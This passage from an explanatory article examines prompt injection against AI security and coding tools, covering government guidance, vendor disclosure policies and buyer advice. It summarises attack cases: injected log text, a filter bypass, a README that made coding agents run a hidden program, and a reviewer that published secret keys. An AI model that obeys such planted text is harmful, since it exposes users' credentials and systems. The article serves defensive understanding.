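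The two documents are partly compatible. The second calls for safeguards against prompt injection when a tool reads logs, and limits autonomous actions to narrow, reversible ones that the organisation has approved in advance. An assistant that ranks alerts for an analyst fits both fairly well. An agent that contains an intrusion across a hospital's network is hard to describe as low-risk, however many safeguards it has.

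The Australian Signals Directorate argues that defenders will gain an advantage only if they adopt these tools at least as quickly as attackers do and have enough staff to check and fix what the tools find. The agency consulted Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on that advice, and all three sell the tools. The Glasswing backlog supports the condition about staff better than the one about speed.

UK advice is also cautious. Cunningham describes interim NCSC guidance that ties controls to an agent's level of autonomy and gives each agent its own identity, so that staff can monitor it separately. A text in New Business that appears to come from the NCSC tells organisations to start small and plan for failure. David C went further in the December 2025 post on prompt injection, writing that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

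David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model that has just read a stranger's email could not then close the alert about it, because the stranger couldn't. Many commercial triage products would break this rule.

### Is a successful injection a vulnerability?

Companies that run software normally learn about a vulnerability from a public notice and then install a fix. Injection often falls outside that process, as the responses to five reports show:

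| What researchers reported | Response |
|---|---|
| Windows logged 240 characters of injected text from a failed login | Microsoft judged it below its bar for immediate servicing |
| Injected log text got past Google's Model Armor filter | Google called guardrail bypasses out of scope |
| Friendly Fire ran a hidden program through Claude Code and Codex | The attack fell outside both Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies |
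| Google's log assistant displayed a phishing link | Google fixed it and paid a reward |
| Anthropic's code reviewer published secret keys | Anthropic rated it 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and blocked one command |

The LevelBlue tester had contacted Microsoft about the length of the login fields, so the company's decision did not address whether one of its AI products was safe.

Google's reply to Shah was much broader. It excluded guardrail bypasses "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is."

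The companies tend to accept a report when they can fix the problem by changing a specific piece of software. According to the AI Now Institute, Anthropic had issued three patches in six months for attacks through settings files, which Claude Code applies automatically. Friendly Fire used an ordinary README, which the model only reads, and no patch can ensure that a model is never misled by persuasive documentation.

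There is a reasonable argument for drawing the line there. A probabilistic filter will always let some attacks through, and a company that paid for every new wording that worked would keep paying without making the product much safer. The argument against it is that the victim suffers the same harm either way. An attacker who runs a program on a developer's computer can steal the same passwords whether they got in through a faulty line of code or a misleading README.

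David C calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability and warns that no product can fully remove it. That description seems the most useful, because it counts a weakness as a vulnerability whether or not a complete fix exists.

### What this means for buyers

A product with no listed vulnerabilities may still be easy to attack with prompt injection. If the vendor treats injection as expected behaviour, customers may get no warning or deadline for a fix, and the weakness may not appear in the databases their scanners check. Researchers also have less reason to report a weakness privately if the vendor has ruled it out of scope.

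Buyers can deal with some of this in the contract. They can ask the vendor to treat outcomes such as a leaked key, an unapproved command, or an alert about a real attack being closed because of text an outsider wrote as security incidents, whatever the cause. They can also require notice of any change to the model or its default permissions, such as Anthropic's switch to auto mode as the default in Claude Code.

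The Australian guide includes questions for vendors that apply directly to injection. Buyers can ask what improvements in detection and response times have been measured in real operations, what the product does when its AI component fails, whether they can switch that component off without losing the rest, and whether investigators can later reconstruct the model's inputs and decisions. The guide also tells buyers to test a tool on their own systems with malicious activity included, because a vendor's demonstration is not enough.

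David C advises buyers to distrust any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer vendors who can explain how they reduce the risk. A vendor that understands the risk should be able to name an attack that still works against its product and describe what the attacker would gain.
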